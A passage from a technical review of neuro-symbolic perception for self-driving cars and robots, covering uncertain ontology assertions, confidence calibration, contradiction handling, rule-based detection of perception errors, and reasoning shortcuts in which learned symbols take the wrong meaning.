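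"Unknown" is a more honest answer, but a reasoner also returns it for an empty lane unless someone has stated that the list of pedestrians is complete, so it cannot serve as a warning. A car that stopped whenever a pedestrian's presence was unknown would never move, but continuing at the same speed is also a decision. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), which uses OWL and rules to specify how a vehicle should behave, leaves uncertainty about perception to the vehicle's technical implementation.

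The implementation needs a probability, which can be calculated as in this hypothetical example. Suppose 2% of 100,000 frames contain a pedestrian. The detector finds the pedestrian in 95% of the frames with one (its recall) and never raises a false alarm.

- 2,000 frames contain a pedestrian, and the detector misses 100 of them.
- 98,000 frames contain none, and the detector correctly reports them empty.
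- It therefore reports 98,100 frames empty, and 100 of these contain a pedestrian.

About 1 in 980 of the frames that the detector reports empty will contain a pedestrian. The chance was 1 in 50 before the detector ran, so an empty report is good evidence, though not proof, that no pedestrian is there. The chance also depends on the street. Outside a school, where 30% of frames might contain a pedestrian, about 1 in 48 of the frames the same detector reported empty would contain one. Misses will also cluster in consecutive frames, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one frame looks much the same a tenth of a second later.

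Whether to slow down also depends on what is at stake. Slowing is worthwhile when pH > C, where p is the probability that someone is there, H is the harm that slowing would prevent if so, and C is the disadvantage of slowing. All three values have to come from outside the logic. With p at 1 in 980, H has to be more than 980 times C. Outside the school, a ratio of H to C of 48 is enough.

Chen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to decide when a car should consult a larger model in the cloud. Their system generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path through each and estimates how much better the plan would be if the car knew which version was true. A small doubt about something beside the path can therefore matter more than great uncertainty about a distant object, which may not affect the plan at all. In a driving simulator, the system made half as many unnecessary requests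 as one that consulted the cloud at fixed intervals, and navigation success rose by more than 6%.

### From a model's words to ontology classes

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed example, from household robotics, of how errors enter an A-Box. A language model plans kitchen tasks for a simulated robot, and an OWL reasoner checks each step before the robot acts. A vision-language model supplies the assertions in three stages. It first lists the objects in the image, then names each object's material and state from a cropped picture, and finally names the relations between objects. Code maps the text tags to classes, so that "metal" becomes MetallicObject.

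The checker simulates the plan and looks for unsafe states. In one example, the plan puts a pot in a microwave and turns the microwave on. Under the T-Box's axioms, all pots are made of metal and a running microwave containing metal is unsafe, so the reasoner rejects the last step. The language model receives the reason for the rejection and revises the plan to use a glass bowl.

Wu and colleagues describe the mapping from tags to classes as brittle. A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, may use a synonym that the code does not match to the right class, so the relevant rule never applies. They also point out that a model may confuse glass with clear plastic, which looks similar but has very different safety properties, such as heat resistance. A wrong object class can have the same effect as a wrong material. If the model labels the metal pot as a bowl, the axiom about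 pots no longer supplies the material, which then depends entirely on the material tag.

Such an error would leave almost no trace. Wu and colleagues chose the open-world assumption so that a missing fact would not count as false. But their checking procedure returns "safe" whenever the reasoner derives no unsafe state, so the final decision relies on a closed-world assumption. They partly compensate with explicit axioms about ignorance, such as one that classifies a running microwave as unsafe if it contains an object of unknown material. These axioms help when the model outputs "unknown", but not when it wrongly outputs "glass" or omits the object.

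On 210 kitchen tasks, the full system produced no plans with hazardous actions and met the goal conditions in 77.3% of tasks. However, a person had reviewed and corrected the A-Box beforehand, so this result covers only the planning and checking. In a separate test on 30 scenes, the vision-language pipeline had an F1 score of 76.3% for naming objects, compared with 35.8% for a pipeline that began with a conventional detector. F1 penalises both missed and false objects. Wu and colleagues prefer false objects to missed ones because if the pipeline missed a single bottle of chemicals, the checker could not recognise the hazard.

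### What happens to the scores

The prompt for the first stage of that pipeline tells the model to set every confidence score to 1.0. Other systems apply a threshold, which discards almost as much. Suppose a mapping step accepts everything that scores above 0.5, and three assertions about a new pedestrian, o5, come with these scores:

- Pedestrian(o5): 0.8
- is_near(o5, l1): 0.9
- Driveable_Lane(l1): 0.7

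The reasoner treats all three assertions as true and derives that o5 has access to the road. The trace presents this conclusion as certain. If the scores are correct probabilities and the assertions are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

If nothing is known about how the assertions depend on each other, the probability that all three hold can only be narrowed to between 0.4 and 0.7. Their probabilities of error are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. In the worst case the errors never coincide, so at least one occurs with probability 0.6, and all three assertions hold with probability 0.4. In the best case the errors overlap as much as possible, and all three hold whenever the least probable assertion does, which has probability 0.7.

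Rules with more conditions make this problem worse. In *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, the more complex risks combine several objects, their relations and their states over time. If a rule had ten independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten hold would be about 0.35. If the conditions were not independent, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

As a remedy, in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) propose a knowledge graph that stores facts with their source and a confidence score. In their example, which they did not test in an experiment, a robot has to fasten a screw. A vision-language model estimates the screw's thread size as M3 with confidence 0.70, while the hole's thread size comes from a design file with confidence 1.00, so an auditor can see which value needs checking.

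Storing scores does not combine them, though. In this example, the planner's query about whether the screw fits the hole returns only "True", although the answer depends on three uncertain facts: that the object is a screw (0.93), that its thread is M3 (0.70) and that the other object is a threaded hole (0.88). The probability that all three are true is about 0.57 if they are independent, and between 0.51 and 0.70 otherwise. Wickramarachchi and colleagues intend the planner to hold back facts with low confidence, but a filter that checks facts one at a time would miss a conclusion whose facts each pass but are too unlikely to all be true.

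Probabilistic logics combine the probabilities of uncertain assertions into a probability for each conclusion. In a common approach, each uncertain assertion is either present or absent, and every combination of these choices is a possible world with its own probability. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds in which it follows, which is the same as the probability that at least one of its justifications is wholly true.

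Suppose o5 may also be near a second lane, l2, with probability 0.6, and l2 is drivable with probability 0.9. The conclusion now has two justifications, with probabilities 0.504 and 0.432. Treating them as independent gives 0.72, which is too high because both need o5 to be a pedestrian. The correct calculation counts that assertion once:

0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.7)(1 − 0.6 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.66

A reasoner that tracks justifications can do this automatically, although the number of worlds doubles with every uncertain assertion. The reliability of the result still depends on how accurate the scores are and whether the assertions are independent, as assumed.

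### Calibration and fog

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Of all the objects that a detector reports as cars with a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be cars. Feng and colleagues describe how to test this: sort the predictions into intervals by score, then compare the average score p in each interval with the share q that turned out to be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap,

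ECE = Σ (Nₜ / N) |pₜ − qₜ|,

where Nₜ is the number of predictions in interval t and N is the total. Researchers have found both overconfident and underconfident networks this way. If the detector in the previous example were right only 60%, 70% and 50% of the time at scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the probability of the conclusion would fall from 0.504 to 0.21.

General vision-language models have the same problem. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, every model tested on WorldVQA, a benchmark for recognising what is in an image, gave high confidence to wrong answers. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and newer models have since replaced them all.

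Good calibration on average can also hide a failure under particular conditions. Suppose one frame in ten is foggy, and detections scored 0.8 are correct 85% of the time in clear air but only 35% of the time in fog. Overall they are correct 80% of the time, so the detector passes the calibration test even though its scores in fog are badly misleading.

Fog also causes several errors at once. Suppose a car has two cameras, and each misses a pedestrian 1% of the time in clear air and 41% of the time in fog. If fog is present 10% of the time, each camera misses 5% overall. Even if the cameras err independently within each kind of weather, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 59 times, and nearly all of these double misses happen in fog. Assuming independence overall would give once in 400. Glare or a dirty lens can similarly affect all the assertions derived from a single image.

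A calibrated score also covers only the objects that the detector reports. A missed pedestrian has no score at all.

### How reliable is perception now?

The most recent evidence on general-purpose models comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them about images, and tested 18 models on them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted as passed only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 85.8%, with the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%.

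Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the cases in which a model failed a question. Relations such as is_near and is_occluded depend on getting these details right. More computation helps little with vision. Reducing the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, lowered its score by only 3.1 points on vision, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks.

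Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary scenes. They also do not apply to the specialised detectors in cars. But they show that a model can answer a simple visual question correctly several times and then get a near-identical one wrong, which is a problem for any system that fills an A-Box by continually asking such questions.

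*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies the causes of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. Perception errors caused 53% of the failures. The two most common causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). These roughly correspond to missed objects and wrong classes in an A-Box.

Models also tend to fail on the same items. In one group of spatial questions from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that, before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in all three runs. These shared failures weaken Wu and colleagues' suggestion to ask a more powerful vision-language model for a second opinion when the reasoner returns "unknown". A second model can catch some errors,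 but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

### Planning for several possible scenes

Two recent proposals pass the uncertainty on to the planner instead of settling it in the mapping step. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), a robot queries a vision-language model about facts such as whether a cabinet is open. The system reads the model's probabilities for the answers "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means the image does not contain enough evidence. If "null" is the most likely answer, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, its probability is that of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

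In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) developed an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of possible states whose total probability reaches a chosen level, θ. It starts with the most probable state, generates others by changing one fact at a time, and considers them from most to least probable. It skips any state that breaks a rule of the task, such as one in which an object is in two places.

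In their example, a robot has to put milk on a shelf. The model gives a probability of 0.60 that the top shelf is clear and 0.95 that the bottom shelf is clear. If the two are independent, there are four states:

| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 0.57 |
| blocked | clear | 0.38 |
| clear | blocked | 0.03 |
| blocked | blocked | 0.02 |

A system that accepts the most probable state may choose the top shelf and knock over a hidden jar. With θ = 0.9, the set contains the first two states, and the planner chooses the bottom shelf because it is the only one clear in both. The trace also improves, since it can list the alternatives the planner considered.

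The result depends on θ. At θ = 0.97 the third state joins the set, and neither shelf is clear in every state. Because states are chosen by probability alone, regardless of how bad each would be, the set can also leave out a rare danger. In the example of the empty frames, the state "no pedestrian" has a probability of about 99.9%, so even at θ = 0.99 the set contains only that state.

Both proposals treat the facts as independent before they apply the rules of the task, and Azran and Keren concede that reality probably violates this assumption. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model with independent concepts can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them. Suppose a carton is equally likely to be on either of two shelves. A model that gives each shelf an independent probability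 of 0.5 assigns 0.25 to each of four combinations, including "both shelves" and "neither". Applying the rule that nothing can be in two places removes "both", but leaves "neither" with a probability of one third. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, proves that common training methods bias such models towards overconfidence.

Repeated observations can also inflate confidence. Azran and colleagues update each fact by adding the log-odds of every new observation. Starting from 0.5, five observations of 0.8 raise the probability to 0.999. That is correct if the observations are independent, but five views of the same glare from the same angle would raise it just as much, even though the repeated views add no new information.

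Azran and colleagues report that tasks in simulated households succeed more often than with a single true-or-false state, and Azran and Keren report safer and more successful plans. Azran and Keren also state that the set contains the true state with probability θ only if the underlying probabilities are well calibrated.

### When a concept has no sharp boundary

In A.U.T.O., "near" means less than 4 metres away. If a pedestrian stands 4.2 m from the lane but the system places her at 3.8 m, the 0.4 m error reverses the conclusion, and the trace contains a valid derivation that she has access to the road. Feng and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what an object is from uncertainty about where it is. A detector's class score reflects only the first, so it can be high even when the pedestrian's estimated position is wrong.

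If position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and nothing else is known about where she is, a measured distance of 3.8 m means a 69% probability that the true distance is below 4 m. At 3.2 m the probability is 98%. A mapping step could attach these probabilities to is_near instead of a plain "true".

The 4 m limit is also arbitrary. Even if a perfect measurement put the pedestrian 4.01 m from the lane, people could still disagree about whether she is near it. Better sensors would reduce uncertainty about her position but not this vagueness.

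Fuzzy logic represents vagueness with degrees of truth. "Near" might be fully true up to 3 m, fully false from 5 m and partly true in between, so that a pedestrian at 3.8 m is near to degree 0.6. This number describes how well "near" fits her distance and is not a probability. She is definitely there, and a car might give her a little more room. If there were instead a 60% chance that a pedestrian exists, the car would need a plan that works whether or not she does. A system that stores both numbers in one "confidence" field makes them impossible to tell apart.

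Comparisons avoid an arbitrary threshold, and they seem easier to judge. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding, people correctly answered 87.2% of relational questions, such as which object is closer to another, but only 71.3% of questions that involved a threshold for "near". GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, though on a different selection of questions. An ontology designer could therefore use relations such as "closer to the lane than to the building" where the purpose allows.

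### When assertions contradict each other

Suppose a camera reports that object o7 is a pedestrian, a laser scanner reports that it is a post, and the T-Box states that nothing is both:

Pedestrian ⊓ Post ⊑ ⊥

The sign ⊥ stands for the empty concept. No interpretation can make all these statements true, so the knowledge base has no model and trivially entails every statement, including that the road is clear, that it is blocked and that the van is a bicycle. A reasoner has to check for consistency before anyone uses its conclusions.

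The check works only if the T-Box contains an axiom stating that pedestrians and posts are disjoint. Without it, a reasoner would accept o7 as both. When there is a conflict, the justification is the smallest set of clashing statements, here the two assertions and the axiom, but it does not show which of them is false.

Wu and colleagues tested how their planner handles problems of this kind by altering the A-Box in three scenarios. They described a plate as both plastic and metallic, set the contents of a spray bottle to "unknown", and removed the knife from a tomato-slicing task. In every trial the system declined to produce a hazardous plan, and the results list its response as asking the user. Three scenarios are very few, and the third is easier than it looks because the plan cannot proceed without the knife. If the object missing from the A-Box had been a bottle of bleach beside the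 ammonia, its absence would not have stopped the plan.

A car often can't wait for an answer the way a kitchen robot can. Three families of methods let a system continue despite a contradiction.

**Repair** removes just enough assertions to restore consistency, usually leaving the T-Box alone. The example has two minimal repairs, deleting Pedestrian(o7) or deleting Post(o7). A system could delete the assertion with the lower score, or keep both repairs and compare what follows from each. If o7 is near a drivable lane, "an object is near the lane" follows from both repairs, while "a vulnerable road user has access to the road" follows only from the repair that keeps Pedestrian(o7). Cautious reasoning accepts only what follows from every repair, and brave reasoning accepts whatever follows from at least one. For safety, it makes sense to use brave reasoning to recognise hazards and cautious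 reasoning before concluding that an action is safe.

**Belief revision** handles new information that conflicts with existing beliefs. The system accepts the new statement and withdraws as few earlier beliefs as possible, starting with the least trusted. If o7 starts walking, the system withdraws Post(o7) and everything that depended on it. The object was a pedestrian all along, so the earlier assertion was wrong, and so were any decisions that relied on it. An update, by contrast, records a change in the world. When a traffic light turns green, the earlier assertion that it was red remains true of the earlier moment.

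**Paraconsistent reasoning** leaves the contradiction in place and changes the logic so that not everything follows from it. One version has four truth values: true, false, both and neither. Pedestrian(o7) can be both true and false without affecting conclusions about the van, but some ordinary inferences no longer work. From "o7 is a pedestrian or a post" and "o7 is not a post", a classical reasoner concludes that o7 is a pedestrian. This inference can fail in the four-valued logic because "o7 is a post" may be both true and false.

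All three methods affect what an investigator can learn later. If a repair deletes Pedestrian(o7) and the log keeps only the consistent A-Box, the trace will show a post but not that a camera reported a person. The log therefore has to include the withdrawn assertion, its source and score, and the reason the system withdrew it.

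## Can stored knowledge expose or correct perception errors?

If a camera reports a pedestrian where a laser scanner reports a post, the contradiction is a problem for the reasoner, but it is also evidence that one report is wrong. Domain knowledge rules out some combinations of assertions, so engineers can search an A-Box for those combinations and treat each one as a possible perception error. The assertions could come from several detectors, a map or concepts read from inside the network. Each alert identifies the rule and the assertions that broke it, so engineers can see why it was raised.

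Most useful rules describe patterns that are unusual but possible, so a match may be a real event rather than a perception error. Polavaram, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Awareness and Interpretability of Rare Occurrences for Discovery and Formalization*, search for the first three patterns below. The fourth comes from Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*.

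| Pattern in the A-Box | Possible perception error | Possible real cause |
|---|---|---|
| A wheel near a drivable lane, attached to no vehicle | The detector missed the rest of the vehicle | The wheel came off |
| A stroller near a lane in one frame and absent from the next | The detector missed it the second time | Someone pushed it behind a van |
| A traffic sign that is part of a vehicle | The sign is false, or it disrupted the detection of the vehicle | A school bus has its stop arm out |
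| Several cars leave a lane at the same place, and no obstacle is in the A-Box | The detector missed an obstacle | The lane ends ahead |

Giving each rule a weight is one way to allow for real causes. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street* points out that an object on a crossing near a traffic sign is probably a person but could be a dog or a construction barrier. The researchers learned the weights from recorded images and combined the rules with a network's predictions. They report that this made the predictions more robust to distorted images. However, they took object outlines from correct annotations, so they didn't test the rules on missed or false objects.

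### Three detectors and one graph

Polavaram and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, built CAIRO, a tool for testing detectors on recorded images. Two detectors process each image first. One has a fixed list of classes, and the other looks for whatever a text prompt describes. A segmentation model then outlines the detected regions more precisely, and another model classifies each outlined region to fill gaps left by the two detectors.

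Code measures properties of each region, such as its colour, distance and position relative to other regions, and writes them into an OWL graph of the frame. A reasoner then checks this graph against hand-written rules for failure patterns. People check the outlines, refine the rules and resolve ambiguous cases.

In the main example, the researchers manipulated a street image so that a small stop sign appeared on a large vehicle, and the fixed-list detector no longer reported the vehicle at all. The third model classified the added region as a traffic sign, which triggered this rule:

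TrafficSign(s) ∧ is_part_of(s, v) ∧ Vehicle(v) ∧ highOcclusion(v) → flag s

The rule requires Vehicle(v), so one of the other models must already have found the vehicle. A program that compared the models' lists would also have detected the disagreement. The rule also describes the circumstances, which suggested what to test next. When the researchers changed the size of the sign, the detector found the vehicle at some sizes but not at others. This experiment is better evidence that the sign caused the miss than the rule is.

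A second example is less convincing. The detector recognised a car on a desert road with 97% confidence. After an image generator replaced the background, the detector labelled the car a person with 99% confidence. In both pictures, CAIRO flagged the car's wheels as disproportionate and its licence plate as missing, so these flags would not have helped anyone tell the wrong detection from the right one. The only new flag in the second picture was for missing lane markings.

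Polavaram and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations and give no quantitative evaluation, so it is unknown how many failures the rules find or how often they raise false alarms. Processing a frame took about 17 minutes on average, 14 of them in the reasoner, which limits the system to offline use.

### Choosing which detectors to trust

Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler check in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, where the only domain rule is that an object cannot belong to two classes. They trained six detectors on simulated aerial images, each detector on a different kind of weather, then ran all six on scenes with mixed weather. For each detector, the system learns rules of the form "if this detector reports class c and a certain cue is present, suspect an error". One cue is a bounding box whose size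 is unusual for its class.

The system then selects a set H of detector and class pairs to trust, such as the pedestrians reported by the detector trained in fog:

maximise Pred(H) subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ

Pred(H) is the number of labels that the trusted pairs assign, Inc(H) is the rate of conflicts between those labels, and δ is the highest conflict rate allowed. Maximising the number of labels stops the system from avoiding conflicts by discarding nearly everything. Across 15 test sets, the F1 score averaged 13.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single detector's. On the hardest test set, it rose only from 0.18 to 0.21.

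In a follow-up with newer detectors, the logic appears to contribute less. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.55 for the best single detector and 0.63 and 0.64 for two versions of its method. A simple vote among the detectors that had reported an object also scored 0.64, so most of the improvement came from using several detectors. The method did better than voting when the researchers made three of the six detectors give the same wrong label. When they did this for 90% of objects, the method scored 0.42 and the vote scored 0.35.

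The follow-up also replaced the hand-written cues with a learned one, which measures how far a detection's internal features are from those of typical training examples. The F1 scores were nearly identical, although the two kinds of cue caught different mistakes. Combining them made no meaningful difference because the system also discarded more correct detections. On average, the learned error detector found only 19% of the errors, and 74% of its flags were right.

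Neither voting nor this method can recover an object that no detector reported. The tests also don't cover false detections, because the researchers used the correct annotations to remove every detection that matched no real object.

### Inferring a red light from other cars

Other road users can provide evidence of something a car's own detector missed. Kimbrell and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Networks convert images from six cameras into an overhead view and classify what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes. A clustering program finds places where at least two vehicles did the same thing within 20 seconds.

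A logic program then applies rules about these groups. If the vehicle in front has stopped at the light, or a group of vehicles is driving straight across the junction, the light facing the car is probably red. If a group changes lanes away from any junction and the network has detected no obstacle, it has probably missed one. When the rules and the network disagree, the system adopts the rules' answer and gives the reason.

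The researchers ran the rules in two ways: on every frame, and only when the network's estimated uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

| Test | Recordings | Recall: network alone → with rules | Accuracy: network alone → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights, every frame | 8 | 5–41% → 21–99% | 24–76% → 41–85% |
| Stopped vehicles, every frame | 4 | 23–93% → 100% | 23–93% → 100% |
| Red lights, uncertain frames only | 4 | 42–79% → 77–99% | 61–79% → 83–96% |
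| Animals, uncertain frames only | 2 | 0% → 29–33% | 93–94% → 95–96% |

The perfect score for stopped vehicles is the least informative result, because a program that always answered "obstacle" would also have scored 100%. Every frame contained an obstruction and every recording contained a group lane change, so false alarms were impossible.

The gains for red lights are large partly because the network was weak. In two of the eight recordings, it found only 5% of the red lights. In one of these, the rules raised accuracy from 24% to 67%, but the published precision and recall imply that the light was red in 78% of the frames, so always answering "red" would have been more accurate, though useless for driving. In three of the eight recordings, always giving the more common answer would have been more accurate than the network and rules together. The researchers also excluded the first few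 frames after a light turned green from the evaluation of the rules because other cars need time to react, but that is when a rule based on those cars' behaviour is most likely to be wrong.

The animal test is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar object. The network was not trained on animals and detected none, but its uncertainty was high when one was in front of the car. With the rules, the system found about a third of the animal frames and raised no false alarms. The percentages suggest that each recording had only about 100 frames and that the system caught two of seven animal frames in one and two of six in the other.

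### Predicting a missing object

The objects a detector finds can also suggest what it missed. *Knowledge-based Entity Prediction for Improved Machine Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth, 2022) gives the example of a ball bouncing across a residential street. Children play with balls and often live on such streets, so a child may be about to follow, even though no detector has reported one. The paper's task is to predict, from a knowledge graph of what is already known, which other classes of object or event a scene contains.

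Their method uses knowledge-graph embeddings. An algorithm represents every node and relation as a vector, in this case a list of 100 numbers, and adjusts the vectors until true triples score higher than false ones. In TransE, the simplest of the three algorithms they tested, the score of a triple (h, r, t) is

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The score is highest when the scene's vector h plus the relation's vector r is close to the vector t of a class in the scene. The program predicts a missing class by scoring the candidates and picking the one with the highest score.

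Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth (2021) report the full tests in *Knowledge-infused Learning for Entity Prediction in Driving Scenes*. They hid some of the links between scenes and classes and measured how many each of three algorithms recovered. On PandaSet, a driving dataset from California, the best algorithm recovered 88.9%. On nuScenes, the same algorithm recovered 13.8%, and the best recovered 36.4%. The 2022 article gives only the PandaSet results, and the survey by Luettin and colleagues describes the method as highly accurate.

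Even the PandaSet figure probably overstates how well the method would find a missed object. The graph contains individual objects as well as classes. The test could hide the link between a scene and the class Pedestrian but leave in the training data the facts that the scene includes pedestrian 12 and that pedestrian 12 is a Pedestrian. The hidden link follows from those two facts, but neither would be in the graph if a detector had missed the pedestrian. When the researchers removed all individual objects, the best accuracy on PandaSet fell to 29.0%. The program also received the number of missing classes, information a car would not have.

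For comparison, the researchers mined the same data for rules of the form "scenes with A and B usually also contain C". These rules recovered 27.2% of the hidden classes, close to what the embeddings achieved without individual objects. An engineer can read such a rule and check how often it held, whereas an embedding gives only a score computed from long lists of numbers, with no premises to inspect.

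Both methods predict a class for the scene as a whole, without a position, so a mapping step cannot turn "there is probably a child" into an assertion that a child is near lane l1. A planner could still use the prediction to raise the probability it assigns to someone being there, as it would outside a school.

### When the second source fails too

A consistency check exposes an error only if something else in the A-Box is right. In CAIRO, all three models process the same image, so a poor image could mislead all of them. In the CARLA study, the cameras that miss an animal must still capture the cars swerving around it, and fog could hide both. Other drivers see the road for themselves, so their behaviour is more independent evidence than a second network's output, but the car can observe it only through its own sensors.

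Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports that on visual tasks where five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. Leiva and colleagues found something similar when they combined a colour camera's detector with an infrared one. The two almost never gave the same object conflicting labels, so the consistency check had almost nothing to correct. The combined F1 was 0.67, slightly below the infrared detector's 0.68. Scores this low mean there were many errors, but when both detectors miss an object, there are no conflicting labels for the check to find.

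A suitable rule must also exist and apply. The CARLA rules depend on groups of vehicles, so they cannot help a single car that meets a deer on an empty road. Their exceptions also depend on perception. The rule that infers an obstacle from a group lane change makes an exception near junctions, where such lane changes are normal. If the network fails to detect the junction, the rule infers an obstacle that isn't there.

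### A stop sign on a school bus

Overwriting the network's output is risky when the scene really is unusual. Suppose a detector correctly reports a stop sign on the side of a stationary school bus. American school buses have a stop arm that swings out while children get on and off, and other drivers have to stop. A rule that traffic signs do not belong to vehicles would mark the detection as an error. If the system deleted the detection, the car might drive past the bus, and the reasoning trace would be logically valid even though the rule was wrong.

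Other drivers' behaviour could make matters worse. Kimbrell and colleagues argue that if a group of cars does not stop for what looks like a stop sign, a human driver will conclude that they misread it. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, six vehicles passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. One was a driverless Waymo car, which drove on after a person in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt. The other drivers and the person who answered the prompt were all wrong. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes an earlier software fault that could make the company's cars slow or stop for a school bus and then continue. Neither source attributes these events to a consistency rule, but the events show that a stop sign on a vehicle can be real and important.

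Whether overwriting helps on balance depends on how often the rule is right. Suppose a fleet's detectors report a sign on a vehicle 150 times, and 100 of these are real stop arms. Deleting the sign every time would correct 50 errors and create 100. Most of the reports might be false on motorways, where school buses rarely stop, but passing a bus while children are crossing is still far worse than braking for a sign that isn't there.

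A neural network can also override correct evidence without a written rule. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tested three vision-language models on images that contradict common sense. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. This suggests that the models had often extracted the correct visual evidence, but learned expectations outweighed it. When a written rule causes the error, an investigator can at least find the rule in the log.

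A system can also raise an alarm and leave the detection in place. Kimbrell and colleagues suggest issuing a warning with an explanation, or having the network process part of the scene again. Another option is to let rules add hazards but never remove them. A rule could then relabel a green light as red, but it could not relabel a red light as green or delete the stop sign on the bus.

Better rules would trigger fewer alarms. In *OLED* (2026), a system that monitors robots for failures, each rule includes the conditions under which it applies, the evidence that counts as a violation and the acceptable exceptions. A sign rule written this way could exempt school buses, but the exemption would work only if the detector recognised the bus.

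*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, wrong thresholds and alert overload among the ways monitors can fail. It recommends specifying the required response to each alarm, its deadline and who has the authority to resolve it, since an alarm is useless once it is too late to act safely. For the school bus, the response could be to stop as if the sign were real and log both the detection and the broken rule. On a motorway, stopping for a picture of a sign on the back of a lorry could cause a collision, so the required response has to depend on the type of road.

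## Can the answers be right while the symbols are wrong?

A consistency rule can expose a false assertion only if the symbols in it mean what their names suggest. If a detector learned the class "pedestrian" from labelled pictures of pedestrians, the assertion Pedestrian(o3) may be false, but it is at least about pedestrians. In some other systems, engineers connect a neural network to a fixed set of rules and train the combination on images labelled only with the correct final answer, such as "stop". Training adjusts the network until the rules produce that answer, and no label indicates which images contain a pedestrian. This saves a lot of work, because each image needs one action label instead of a label for every concept.

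A system can give answers that are right under its rules although its symbols stand for the wrong things. This risk is called a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the problem in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic. The driving example below is adapted from one in that paper.

### A red light that also means "pedestrian"

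Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise proceed". The network has two symbols, pedestrian and red_light. During training, it learns to activate red_light for pedestrians as well as red lights, and never activates pedestrian.

| What is in the scene | pedestrian | red_light | Action under the rule | Action in an emergency | Safe action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
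| Neither | false | false | proceed | proceed | proceed |
| Red light only | false | true | stop | proceed | proceed |
| Pedestrian only | false | true | stop | proceed | **stop** |
| Both | false | true | stop | proceed | **stop** |

Every action in the fourth column is correct, so more training on actions would not change the symbols. But the trace is wrong. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the justification is that there is a red light, together with the rule about red lights.

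If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and change the rule to "in an emergency, proceed if there is no pedestrian", the ambulance drives on in both scenes that contain a pedestrian, as the last two columns show. The justification is that this is an emergency and there is no pedestrian, so the rule allows the vehicle to proceed. The conclusion follows logically, but the premise that there is no pedestrian is false.

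An auditor who compared that premise with the image would notice the mistake at once, but before the rule changed, the auditor had little reason to look because the car always did the right thing. If auditors check traces only after something goes wrong, they will miss reasoning shortcuts until those shortcuts cause harm, so they also need to compare a sample of traces from correct decisions with the images.

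Formal verification can miss the problem too. Engineers might try to prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true. In the example, the proof succeeds trivially because "pedestrian" is never true.

### What rules out a wrong meaning

Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β(c) the action that the rules give for a reported combination c. A network has learned the right meanings if α(g) = g for every g. Training on actions alone cannot exclude a wrong α if

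β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

In the driving example, 26 wrong meanings pass this test. Only "neither" leads to "proceed", so the network has to report it correctly. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", so the network can report any of the three for each of them. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, one of which is correct. The same method gives the other rows below, assuming that the network reports the same combination for all scenes of one kind.

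| What the training data contain | Wrong meanings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Correct actions for three kinds of scene, with none that shows both a pedestrian and a red light | 35 |
| Correct actions for all four kinds of scene | 26 |
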